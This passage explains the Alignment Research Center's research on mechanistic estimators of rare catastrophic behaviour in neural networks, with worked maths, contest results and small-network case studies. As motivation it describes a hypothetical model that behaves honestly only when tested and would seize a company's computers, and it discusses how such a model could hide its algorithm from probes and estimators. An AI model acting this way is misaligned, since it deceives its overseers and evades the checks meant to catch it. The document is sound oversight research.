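With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may use about as much computing time as 10,000 forward passes. If the output is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the variance is 0.25, so the mean squared error must be at most 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point.

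ARC first tried to state the principle without the context c, but that version had a loophole. The advice could contain the average output, and the estimator could repeat it without any account of how the network works. Choosing c at random after the advice is fixed closes the loophole. In a chess example, c might be a position and x the random choices made in the rest of the game. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, far too many for the advice to list an answer for each. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a single context could encode a difficult program that the advice was never meant to explain.

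The limit on the length of π also has a practical purpose, because ARC wants to learn this advice alongside the weights, with a similar amount of computation per step. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its own size.

ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect the output, and its outputs on the 1,024 settings of those ten bits look like coin flips. Given advice that the other 90 bits are irrelevant and time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half the settings and count the rest as 50/50, for a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points. Sampling 512 random inputs gives an error of about 2.2 points, so the mechanistic estimate is better, but not dramatically. After 1,024 runs the mechanistic estimate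 is exact, while sampling is still off by about 1.6 points.

ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling even in such cases would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Its safety plan depends on this, because matching sampling is very easy for rare events. If a catastrophe has a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the permitted squared error is about ε²p. An estimator that always returned 0 would have a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below about ε². For a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸ and a budget of a million forward passes, zero would therefore be accurate enough, but it would be useless as a training signal because it would not change with the weights.

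### Why suitable advice should exist

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when both inputs in the pair (x₁, x₂) are 1 and both inputs in the pair (x₂, x₃) are 1. Each input is 1 half the time, so both inputs in a given pair are 1 a quarter of the time. Presuming that the pairs are independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the pairs share x₂ and so only three inputs need to be 1. This reason for the error is short enough to give as advice.

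ARC's no-coincidence principle generalises this example. Whenever a computation behaves in a way that is very unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there should be a structural reason. For example, a random reversible circuit on five bits acts roughly like a random shuffle of the 32 inputs, so the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is about one in 32!, or one in 2.6 × 10³⁵. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for an explanation. ARC accepts that heuristic arguments often fail, but claims that a better argument would account for each failure.

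Christiano credits the name "no coincidence principle" to the mathematician Timothy Gowers and thinks most working mathematicians and physicists hold some form of the belief. When simulated billiard balls collect at one side of the table, or a search algorithm that should work 1% of the time works 99% of the time, people almost always find out why eventually. But nobody can predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve maths problems drawn from a simple distribution. Christiano thinks the difference is size, and that a good explanation of the model very likely exists.

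Finding the explanation is a separate and riskier bet, and Christiano gives it less than even odds. ARC's plan requires that explaining a phenomenon not be much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them by hand, so Christiano hopes that gradient descent, which finds more complex phenomena, could find their explanations too. The history of mathematics supports this bet less than the first, because mathematicians tend to work on problems they think they can understand, whereas gradient descent selects only for low loss.

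ARC has not settled what form the advice should take. Winer's best guess is some kind of compression, since weights with unusual structure should have a shorter description than random ones. His example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program with the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would specify its weights completely, but running that program would mean repeating all of the training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. *Competing with sampling* sketches a related approach, in which researchers would first build an estimator for weights that nobody can compress efficiently, then apply it to the compressed form of structured weights.

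Winer admits that this part of the agenda contains "a lot of half-baked thoughts" and that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example. He expects good toy examples to be a huge win and says continued failure would be a huge red flag.

In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano clarifies what the advice has to cover. He writes the estimator as G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the computing budget and π is the advice. For a randomly chosen X, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes that one explanation with roughly a trillion numbers will be enough for typical questions. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need about n more bits of advice. ARC no longer expects to choose which of a network's behaviours to explain. The advice should cover all the learned structure, and the estimator should work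 out the unstructured details as its budget allows.

### Gathering the advice during training

The matching sampling principle is about whether good advice exists, but a developer also needs to find it. ARC has therefore stated a second version, "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which includes the random starting weights and the random choices of data at each step, into weights θ. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice π, with a running time of at most the same order as T's. The accuracy condition is the same as before, except that the average is over seeds as well as contexts.

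In practice, E would run alongside training and add to the advice as gradient descent adds structure to the weights. If E took as much computing as training itself, it would double the total. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers that a small increase for avoiding catastrophe, and it is modest compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold increase that OpenAI's sparse models require. But the doubling is ARC's target, while OpenAI's figure comes from existing models.

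Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the goal to a proof by induction. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network.) The base case is an untrained network, whose weights are random. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. ARC has made progress on the base case, mainly with a method called cumulant propagation. Hilton expects the inductive step to be much harder.

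The estimator does not have to check that the advice is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. That average results from luck and selection, so no structure in the weights explains it. An explaining algorithm that followed the search can include a record of it in the advice, but the estimator could not confirm that record quickly. ARC accepts this because the accuracy condition applies to the final estimate, not the advice. Requiring a check would multiply the estimator's time limit by |θ|, a factor of a trillion for the largest models. Because the condition is an average over seeds, an estimator could meet it and still be badly wrong about a small share of training runs.

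### Describing the inputs

The estimator also needs a description of the inputs, such as how often people ask for help with homework. This has to be measured from examples because a network's weights don't reveal it. Winer is willing to learn about the inputs this way, despite the rule against generalising from samples, provided that the analysis of the model is mechanistic. His reason is that gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised most of the outside world in that way, although an attacker could tamper with the training data.

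Even then, an estimator can be more accurate than a count of failures on the same inputs. Suppose each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the model fails on every input above 3. If the true mean is 0, the model fails on 0.135% of inputs. A developer who counted failures among 1,000 inputs would typically be off by 0.12 percentage points, nearly as much as the failure rate itself. If the developer instead used those inputs to estimate the mean, then computed how much of the curve lies above 3, the result would typically be off by about 0.014 percentage points.

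The gain depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If extreme inputs were more common than the curve predicts, the second method would understate the failure rate however many examples it used. Real inputs are far more complicated. ARC has spent little time on them so far and plans to study them after it can explain networks whose inputs it can define exactly.

### Why the loss might resist obfuscation

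With all these parts in place, the developer could train on

L = L_task + λ·p̂

where p̂ is the estimated chance of catastrophe and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula looks like the one for training against a probe, but p̂ concerns what the network would do, not which activations carry the information. Moving information around inside B, which can defeat a probe, would not change what B does with a real chance to seize a company's computers, so an accurate estimate would stay the same.

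The estimate can also differ between A and B when their outputs in training are the same. A reader asked Christiano why a model that would game the evaluation in training would not game the explanation instead. He answered that a mechanistic loss, unlike a behavioural one, can penalise a way of thinking that would lead to bad behaviour outside the training inputs. He added that ARC would test any such method against the case of an adversarial model trying to get a low loss. His answer explains what the loss is meant to do, but ARC does not yet have an estimator to test, so the reader's worry remains.

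The estimate equals the true probability of catastrophe plus an error, p̂ = p + e. Gradient descent can lower p̂ by making catastrophes less likely, which lowers p, or by making the estimator miss more of them, which lowers e. The second would be obfuscation in ARC's scheme. To prevent it, the advice has to capture each new piece of structure before gradient descent can exploit the omission.

ARC's main reason for gathering advice during training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means scrambling a program so that it still works, but an observer with a realistic amount of computing time can learn no more from its code than from running it. If the finished weights of B hid its algorithm this well, analysing them would be hopeless, and the developer could only test B's outputs.

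Someone who watched a program being scrambled would have seen the original. Similarly, an explaining algorithm that receives the training seed can follow every step that produced the weights, including any random choices that later act as a secret key. ARC's Winer believes monitoring the training process is necessary for probes to remain reliable against an adversary.

He also hopes that it would give the estimator the same information as the model, because any fact the model learned would go into the advice too. Suppose a model has learned that a new chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If the model planned to use the chemical, the estimated chance of catastrophe should rise, because the advice would contain the same fact. Some people have asked Winer whether this means training a second model that is inherently honest. He thinks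 that is very loosely correct, but for economic reasons he expects developers to use the mechanistic model to align the original network, then deploy that network.

The argument from cryptography is about the worst case and does not show that gradient descent ever scrambles a network in this way. If gradient descent never does, analysing the finished weights might be enough. ARC's research method requires it to plan for the worst case anyway. Watching training could fail in a more ordinary way, because a capability might build up over thousands of updates, each too small to stand out. The explaining algorithm would have to recognise the capability early enough for the penalty to matter.

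The "train and explain" conjecture also leaves a gap at the last step, training against the estimate. Under the conjecture, each fixed training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm. But a training algorithm that lowers p̂ already needs advice from some explaining algorithm E₁. The conjecture guarantees an E₂ that explains the resulting network well, but E₂ may not be the same as E₁. If the developer switched to E₂ during training, the training algorithm would change, and the guarantee would apply to yet another explaining algorithm. To train against its estimate, ARC needs a single explaining algorithm that stays accurate while training uses its output, which is a stronger requirement than the conjecture as ARC has stated it.

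## What ARC has achieved on random and very small networks

ARC cannot yet explain a network as it trains, but it can estimate the behaviour of some untrained networks. Their weights are random, so they have no learned structure for advice to describe, and an estimator can work from the weights alone. Estimating the behaviour of random networks is the base case of the induction that ARC hopes to carry through training.

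### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation starts with a statistical description of all the inputs together and calculates how each layer changes that description. Unlike sampling, it does not run the network on any input.

The description is a list of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means of the activations. The second-order ones are their variances and covariances, which measure how much each activation varies and how much two activations rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided an activation's distribution is, and also three-way relationships that don't show up in any pair. For a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher orders measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve.

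Take a network with one input x, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes

- h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- output = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

By symmetry, h₁ and h₂ both have mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341. The quantity inside the last ReLU therefore has mean μ = 0.399 + 0.399 − 1 = −0.202. If h₁ and h₂ were independent, its variance would be 0.682 and its standard deviation σ would be 0.826. Treating it as a bell curve, the mean output is

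μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 0.238

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The true mean is 0.167, so this estimate is 43% too high.

Most of the error comes from assuming that h₁ and h₂ are independent. h₁ is zero when x is negative and h₂ is zero when x is positive, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Including the covariance reduces the variance to 0.682 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.363. The same formula then gives 0.153, which is 8% too low.

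The rest of the error comes from treating h₁ + h₂ as a bell curve. The sum equals |x|, which is never negative and has a long tail to the right. Its third cumulant is 0.218, and correcting for that raises the estimate to 0.165, within 1% of the truth. Further terms do not always help, and adding the one for the fourth cumulant takes the estimate back down to 0.158.

With only two neurons, the higher-order terms aren't guaranteed to be small. In a wide random network, each neuron sums many small contributions, so its input roughly follows a bell curve, and the higher-order terms matter less as the network gets wider.

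### Beating sampling on wide networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for cumulants of any order and tests it on random MLPs. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its mean output over normally distributed inputs. Most theory about wide networks instead describes how the output for a fixed input varies across random networks.

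Much of the work went into handling terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. At width 256, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√256, or 0.06. Its cube is about 0.0002, so the algorithm can drop it. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1, and the cube is also around 1. The algorithm therefore handles repeated neurons separately. When the team removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. ARC had proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, but Hilton writes that ARC discovered these details only because it had made beating sampling its goal.

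Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a typical error of ε in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the speedup is of order n. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not, and that ε is at most of order 1/n. At width 256, reaching a typical error of 1/256 by sampling requires about 256² runs, each with about 256² multiplications per layer, or 4.3 billion multiplications per layer in total. The algorithm needs some multiple of 256³, or 17 million. The theorem doesn't specify the multiple, so the team also measured the speedup.

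ARC tested ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, using 17 billion sample runs per network to establish the right answers. Its best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its test inputs evenly instead of picking them at random, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

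Depth reduces the advantage quickly. With two hidden layers the best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000, and with four by 10 to 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The team conjectures that the squared error, as a multiple of the output's variance, is at most

c_K · (L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers, K is the highest order of cumulant tracked and c_K is a constant that depends only on K. With K = 4, doubling the depth makes this bound 16 times worse, and doubling the width as well cancels the effect. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on random MLPs as the depth grows without limit, or on narrow ones when the user wants very high accuracy.

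The algorithms need less arithmetic than sampling but often take longer to run, because a small fraction of their operations takes up most of the running time in the current code. Wu and colleagues expect better engineering to fix this, and Hilton writes that they made no serious attempt to optimise for hardware. Their expectation is plausible, and slow code is a much smaller problem than the restriction to random weights.

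### Rare events

ARC cares most about events too rare for sampling to find. To test this case, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the final neurons output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability of crossing the threshold.

Sampling with N runs is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. The team tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. In some cases the relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1/N. The algorithm beat every other method in the comparison until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

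This is the result closest to ARC's purpose, but it covers rare events whose probabilities are easy to estimate. A neuron in a random network crosses the threshold when many small contributions happen to push in the same direction, and low-order cumulants describe that well. If network B, which is honest only when tested, tried to seize a company's computers, it would do so because of a mechanism that training had built, rather than by chance.

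ARC's earlier work on rare events did use trained networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes experiments that he and Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, ran on small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens, drawn independently. The rare event was that the model's top prediction was a particular token, such as "tree". They chose tokens for which this event had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method enough computation for about 100,000 runs of the model.

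ARC's best method based on the model's internals splits the activations from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 100,000 runs into 10 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

That method beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution in which the event is more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if the event happens once in a million inputs under the original distribution and once in a hundred under the new one, each occurrence counts for one ten-thousandth on average. An accurate estimate then takes far fewer runs.

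Importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that trigger the event. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A tester would have to invent news from 2032 realistic enough to trigger the misbehavior. An estimator that uses the weights might detect that the model misbehaves when three neurons, each responding to a different detail, all fire, even if nobody knows what would make each one fire. The method that Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested could not have done this because it analyzed only the last hidden layer. Importance sampling remains the better method on the trained language models they tested, and the case for replacing it depends on models for which nobody has built an estimator.

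### Training on an estimate

The last step of ARC's plan is gradient descent on an estimate, which ARC's researchers have tried at a very small scale. In his Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) used an estimate of accuracy as a training target. A deduction-projection estimator repeatedly computes how the next step of a computation changes its description of the activations, then simplifies the result to keep it manageable. Cumulant propagation is an estimator of this kind.

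Accuracy measured on sampled inputs is hard to train on directly. Suppose a classifier should output yes when x is above 0 but does so only when x is above 0.1. Moving the cut-off very slightly almost never changes its accuracy on 100 sampled inputs, because no input crosses the cut-off. The slope is then zero, which gives gradient descent no signal. Over the whole bell curve of inputs, however, the accuracy is 96.0% and rises smoothly as the cut-off moves towards 0.

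Developers usually avoid the problem by training on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. Cross-entropy has a useful gradient, but it is a stand-in for accuracy. Gabriel Wu estimated the accuracy of small recurrent networks on a simple algorithmic task and trained on the estimate. This often gave better accuracy than training on cross-entropy, because the gradient pointed more directly toward higher accuracy. He calls it the first compelling example of such estimators beating standard machine learning methods. The method succeeded on trained networks, although they were small and he could specify the inputs exactly.

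Wu and colleagues tried a different task, which they call mechanistic distillation. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, each with four hidden layers. Gradient descent minimised an estimate of the difference between the two networks' outputs, calculated from their weights, so training used no sample inputs. The student learned well, but ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step was slightly more efficient.

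They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student's weights stop being random. The tiny widths probably reduce accuracy too, since a four-layer network of width 8 has L/n = 1/2, where the conjectured bound is weak. The experiment still shows that an estimate can provide a usable gradient. It doesn't show whether this method could train away a rare catastrophic behavior, because the student had none.

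Mechanistic training can also work with real data in simple cases. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues trained small models this way in 2022 on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Fischer's team described each class of image by its cumulants and tracked only means and covariances through the network.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, invited the public to find better estimators for random MLPs. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it was very confident its methods could be significantly improved. It encouraged contestants to use language models and allowed any method, including sampling, though it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

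Each entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must return the mean activation of every neuron. AIcrowd ranks entries by their squared error on the final layer, multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget they use. Fractions below one half count as one half, so an inaccurate entry can't win just by using little computation. If an entry exceeds the budget on a network, AIcrowd replaces its answer with zeros. Software counts the arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage.

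| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

In every round, the compute budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The top prizes for accuracy were $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Each phase also had a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. ARC awards these at its own discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

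Phase 1 did not go as ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one entry that ran every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs. Its score was 4.2 times better than a random-sampling reference, partly because of the bonus for using less than the full budget. Its squared error alone was 2.7 times smaller. By ARC's rule the method is not mechanistic, because it relies on the tested inputs being typical of the untested ones.

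The conjectured bound may explain why sampling did so well. With 32 layers at width 256, L/n is 1/8, so even with third-order cumulants the bound is 1/512 (taking the constant to be 1), far above the 1/65,000 that sampling gives with 65,000 runs. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. This lowered L/n to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling, and the bound to about 1/262,000.

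The published methods may not be the best ones. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, after an extension. The final ranking depends on networks that no contestant has seen, and a participant wrote on the forum that the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. A win for a mechanistic method would support ARC's approach on networks of that shape, but ARC chose the shape to favour such methods. Another win for sampling would be worse news for ARC than the Phase 1 result, because the bound would not explain it as easily.

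### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC has also built mechanistic estimators for mathematical problems other than neural networks. One problem is to estimate the fraction of a high-dimensional sphere that lies on the chosen side of every one of several random planes through its centre. This equals the probability that every output neuron of a one-layer ReLU network is active. With three planes, the first guess is (1/2)³, or one eighth, and the angles between the planes determine the corrections. With many planes, there are too many corrections to keep. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that multiplies in one plane at a time and keeps the information most likely to matter for the remaining planes. Similar methods estimate the number of solutions to random logic puzzles, and they roughly match or beat sampling.

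These successes led ARC to a bolder conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. ARC measured success by cumulative squared error, the sum of the squared errors over increasing budgets. With N samples, the squared error is proportional to 1/N, so the total grows without limit. An estimator whose error falls slightly faster, by a logarithmic factor, can have a finite total.

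This test was attractive because it is completely formal, unlike the requirement that an estimator be mechanistic. If beating sampling in this sense had always been possible, ARC could have asked AI systems to search for estimators with a finite total, and might have found mechanistic ones that way.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced on 4 December 2026 that the conjecture is very likely false (*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*). An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which ARC verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how many times an estimator looks up values. Extending the result to ordinary computing time may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute. ARC had worked on the question for about six months and was about to publish its paper when the counterexample arrived.

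ARC considers this only a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to match sampling. That seems right, because a mechanistic estimator may still be able to match sampling on a problem where no estimator can beat it by a logarithmic factor. Losing the formal test matters more, though the test was imperfect even before the counterexample, since quasi-Monte Carlo often passes it without being mechanistic. The contest has the same problem, because its scores reward accuracy, which can come from a clever choice of test inputs.

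The work took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues call it a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the start. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, so that it can use more capable systems when they arrive.

### What trained networks still need

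Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the most important cumulants are the low-order ones, but training can make higher-order cumulants important too. Suppose training has linked 20 neurons so that the number switched on is always odd, while any 19 of them still behave like independent fair coin flips. If the network misbehaves whenever that number is odd, it always misbehaves. An estimator that tracked cumulants only up to the fourth order would treat the neurons as independent and estimate a 50% chance of misbehavior.

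The link shows up only in a twentieth-order cumulant. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁴⁸ entries in its table of twentieth-order cumulants, so no computer could track them all. Hilton suspects that advice could solve this by specifying which higher-order cumulants to track. The advice could instead describe a structured random process of which the weights would be a typical result, which is related to ARC's idea of compressing the weights. ARC does not have a working version of either approach.

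An example in Gabriel Wu's thesis shows that accounting for the obvious relationships may not be enough to give an accurate estimate. A completed Sudoku grid must satisfy 27 constraints, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 block. Treating all 27 as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Starting from grids whose blocks are already correct, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, so the second estimate is still far too low despite being a large improvement on the first.

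ARC has made some progress on a partly trained network, an MLP with one very wide hidden layer in which the first set of weights is random and gradient descent trains the second. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even here. Instead, it approximates the network with a polynomial and gives the estimator the polynomial's coefficients as advice, which it believes an algorithm could learn alongside the weights. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. For more moderate widths, ARC had only a partial solution in November 2025.

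Full training would also change the first layer, and a useful network would have many layers and take real-world data as input instead of random draws from a bell curve. Even small networks are hard to understand once all their weights have been trained. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that ARC more or less fully understands a trained network with 32 weights but not one with 432.

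## A 432-parameter network that neither programme can explain

The 432-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. A programmer could write a perfect solution in a few lines. ARC released the network in January 2026 as part of AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had recently announced that it was giving up on full reverse-engineering, and Hilton offered the collection as a test for anyone who still thought full understanding was possible.

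Hilton argued that ambitious researchers had spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Some had tried to fully understand networks that balance brackets or do modular arithmetic. But he thinks networks with a few hundred weights probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can understand a language model with billions.

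Both programmes can attempt AlgZoo on equal terms because it removes many of their usual difficulties. The task is known and the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so researchers don't have to collect examples of dishonesty, define a catastrophe or describe the real world.

### The task and the equations

In the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, 2.0, the second-largest number is 1.2, so the right answer is position 1, counting from 0. The network is recurrent, which means that it reads one number at a time and uses the same weights at every step. Between steps it keeps a list of d activations, called the hidden state h. For a sequence x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ it computes

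- h₀ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh·hₜ + W_hi·xₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1
- scores = W_oh·hₙ

The network outputs one score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score. With d hidden neurons and n inputs, W_hi contains d weights, W_hh contains d² and W_oh contains nd. This network has d = 16 and n = 10, for a total of 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 weights.

### What would count as an explanation

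For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, in this case, its accuracy. These estimates vary in quality. For example, someone who knew only that there were ten positions could estimate the accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights.

ARC's more practical standard comes from the matching sampling principle, which requires the estimate to be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same compute. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so ten thousand runs take about 29 million and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to match that on average over many networks, because an estimate for one network could be right by luck.

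Full understanding is a harder standard, which ARC defines using surprise accounting. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input settings. Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each output.

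Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each setting now adds only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the negation of the top half. Checking this takes 22 more comparisons, which add 1 bit each. Since a statement or its negation must be true, the OR always outputs TRUE, so the settings add no more bits and the total is 23.

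ARC then compares the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a network, the amount of optimisation cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. An explanation does not have to be elegant to meet this standard. If a network has memorised a list of facts and no explanation has a lower total than the list, the list is good enough.

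### Ten parameters, fully explained

The smallest of the three networks that Hilton works through has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. After some rescaling that does not change the outputs, the two neurons, a and b, follow these rules at each step:

- new a = ReLU(−p·a + q·b + x)
- new b = ReLU(r·a − s·b − x)

In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. Then Δ = v·b − u·a, where u and v are positive. Δ should be positive exactly when x₁ is smaller than x₀.

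If p, q, r and s were all exactly 1, a would end as ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and b as ReLU(x₀ − x₁). With u and v equal, Δ would then be a positive multiple of x₀ − x₁, and the network would never be wrong. Hilton gives a hand-built network of this kind. In the trained network the numbers are not all 1, so the formula for Δ depends on which neurons are active at the end. There are six regions:

| x₀ | x₁ | Active | Δ |
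|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above r·x₀ | a | u(p·x₀ − x₁) |
| positive | between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | both | (up + vr)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| positive | below p·x₀ | b | v(r·x₀ − x₁) |
| negative | above s·x₀ | a | u(q·x₀ − x₁) |
| negative | between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | both | (uq + vs)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| negative | below q·x₀ | b | v(s·x₀ − x₁) |

Where only one neuron is active, Δ has the right sign. In the top row, for example, x₁ is larger than r·x₀, which is at least p·x₀, so Δ is correctly negative. Mistakes can happen only in the two regions where both neurons are active, one on each side of the line x₀ = x₁.

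In those regions the network makes no errors if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal in size. Training has made them equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The line where Δ changes sign is therefore tilted away from x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region, and the two wedges between the lines add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is (1/2,048)/2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get that close.

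Hilton counts the surprise in bits. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size, adds 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron adds 4. A match to one part in 2¹¹ has a probability of about 1 in 2¹¹, so each of the two near-equalities adds 11. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over, since the calculation is essentially exact.

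The 4 bits look like double counting, because those four comparisons in the table depend only on whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1, which the 14 bits already cover. A total of 36 would still support the same conclusion. Hilton thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate. He can't claim more than that, because nobody has an exact way to count the bits of optimisation in a training run.

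### Why the method stops working

The next network has 32 parameters, with four hidden neurons and three inputs, and is 98.5% accurate. An explanation that checked every region separately would already be too long to count as adequate. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduced the computation and the number of surprising facts to check. They produced two estimates that use different amounts of compute, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they are about the smaller one. The analysis also let them build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

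With 16 neurons and ten steps, there are too many regions to check one by one. Each neuron can be on or off at each step, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable patterns. Most of them may never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 432 weights take up only 13,824 bits when stored at 32 bits each, so an explanation that used just one bit for each of 14,000 regions would be longer than the network itself.

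### Features in the 432-parameter network

The researchers therefore turned to ordinary interpretability and looked for features, meaning quantities that a person can recognise in the hidden state. They numbered the neurons from 0 to 15 and found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others. Their rules are approximately

- new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
- new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

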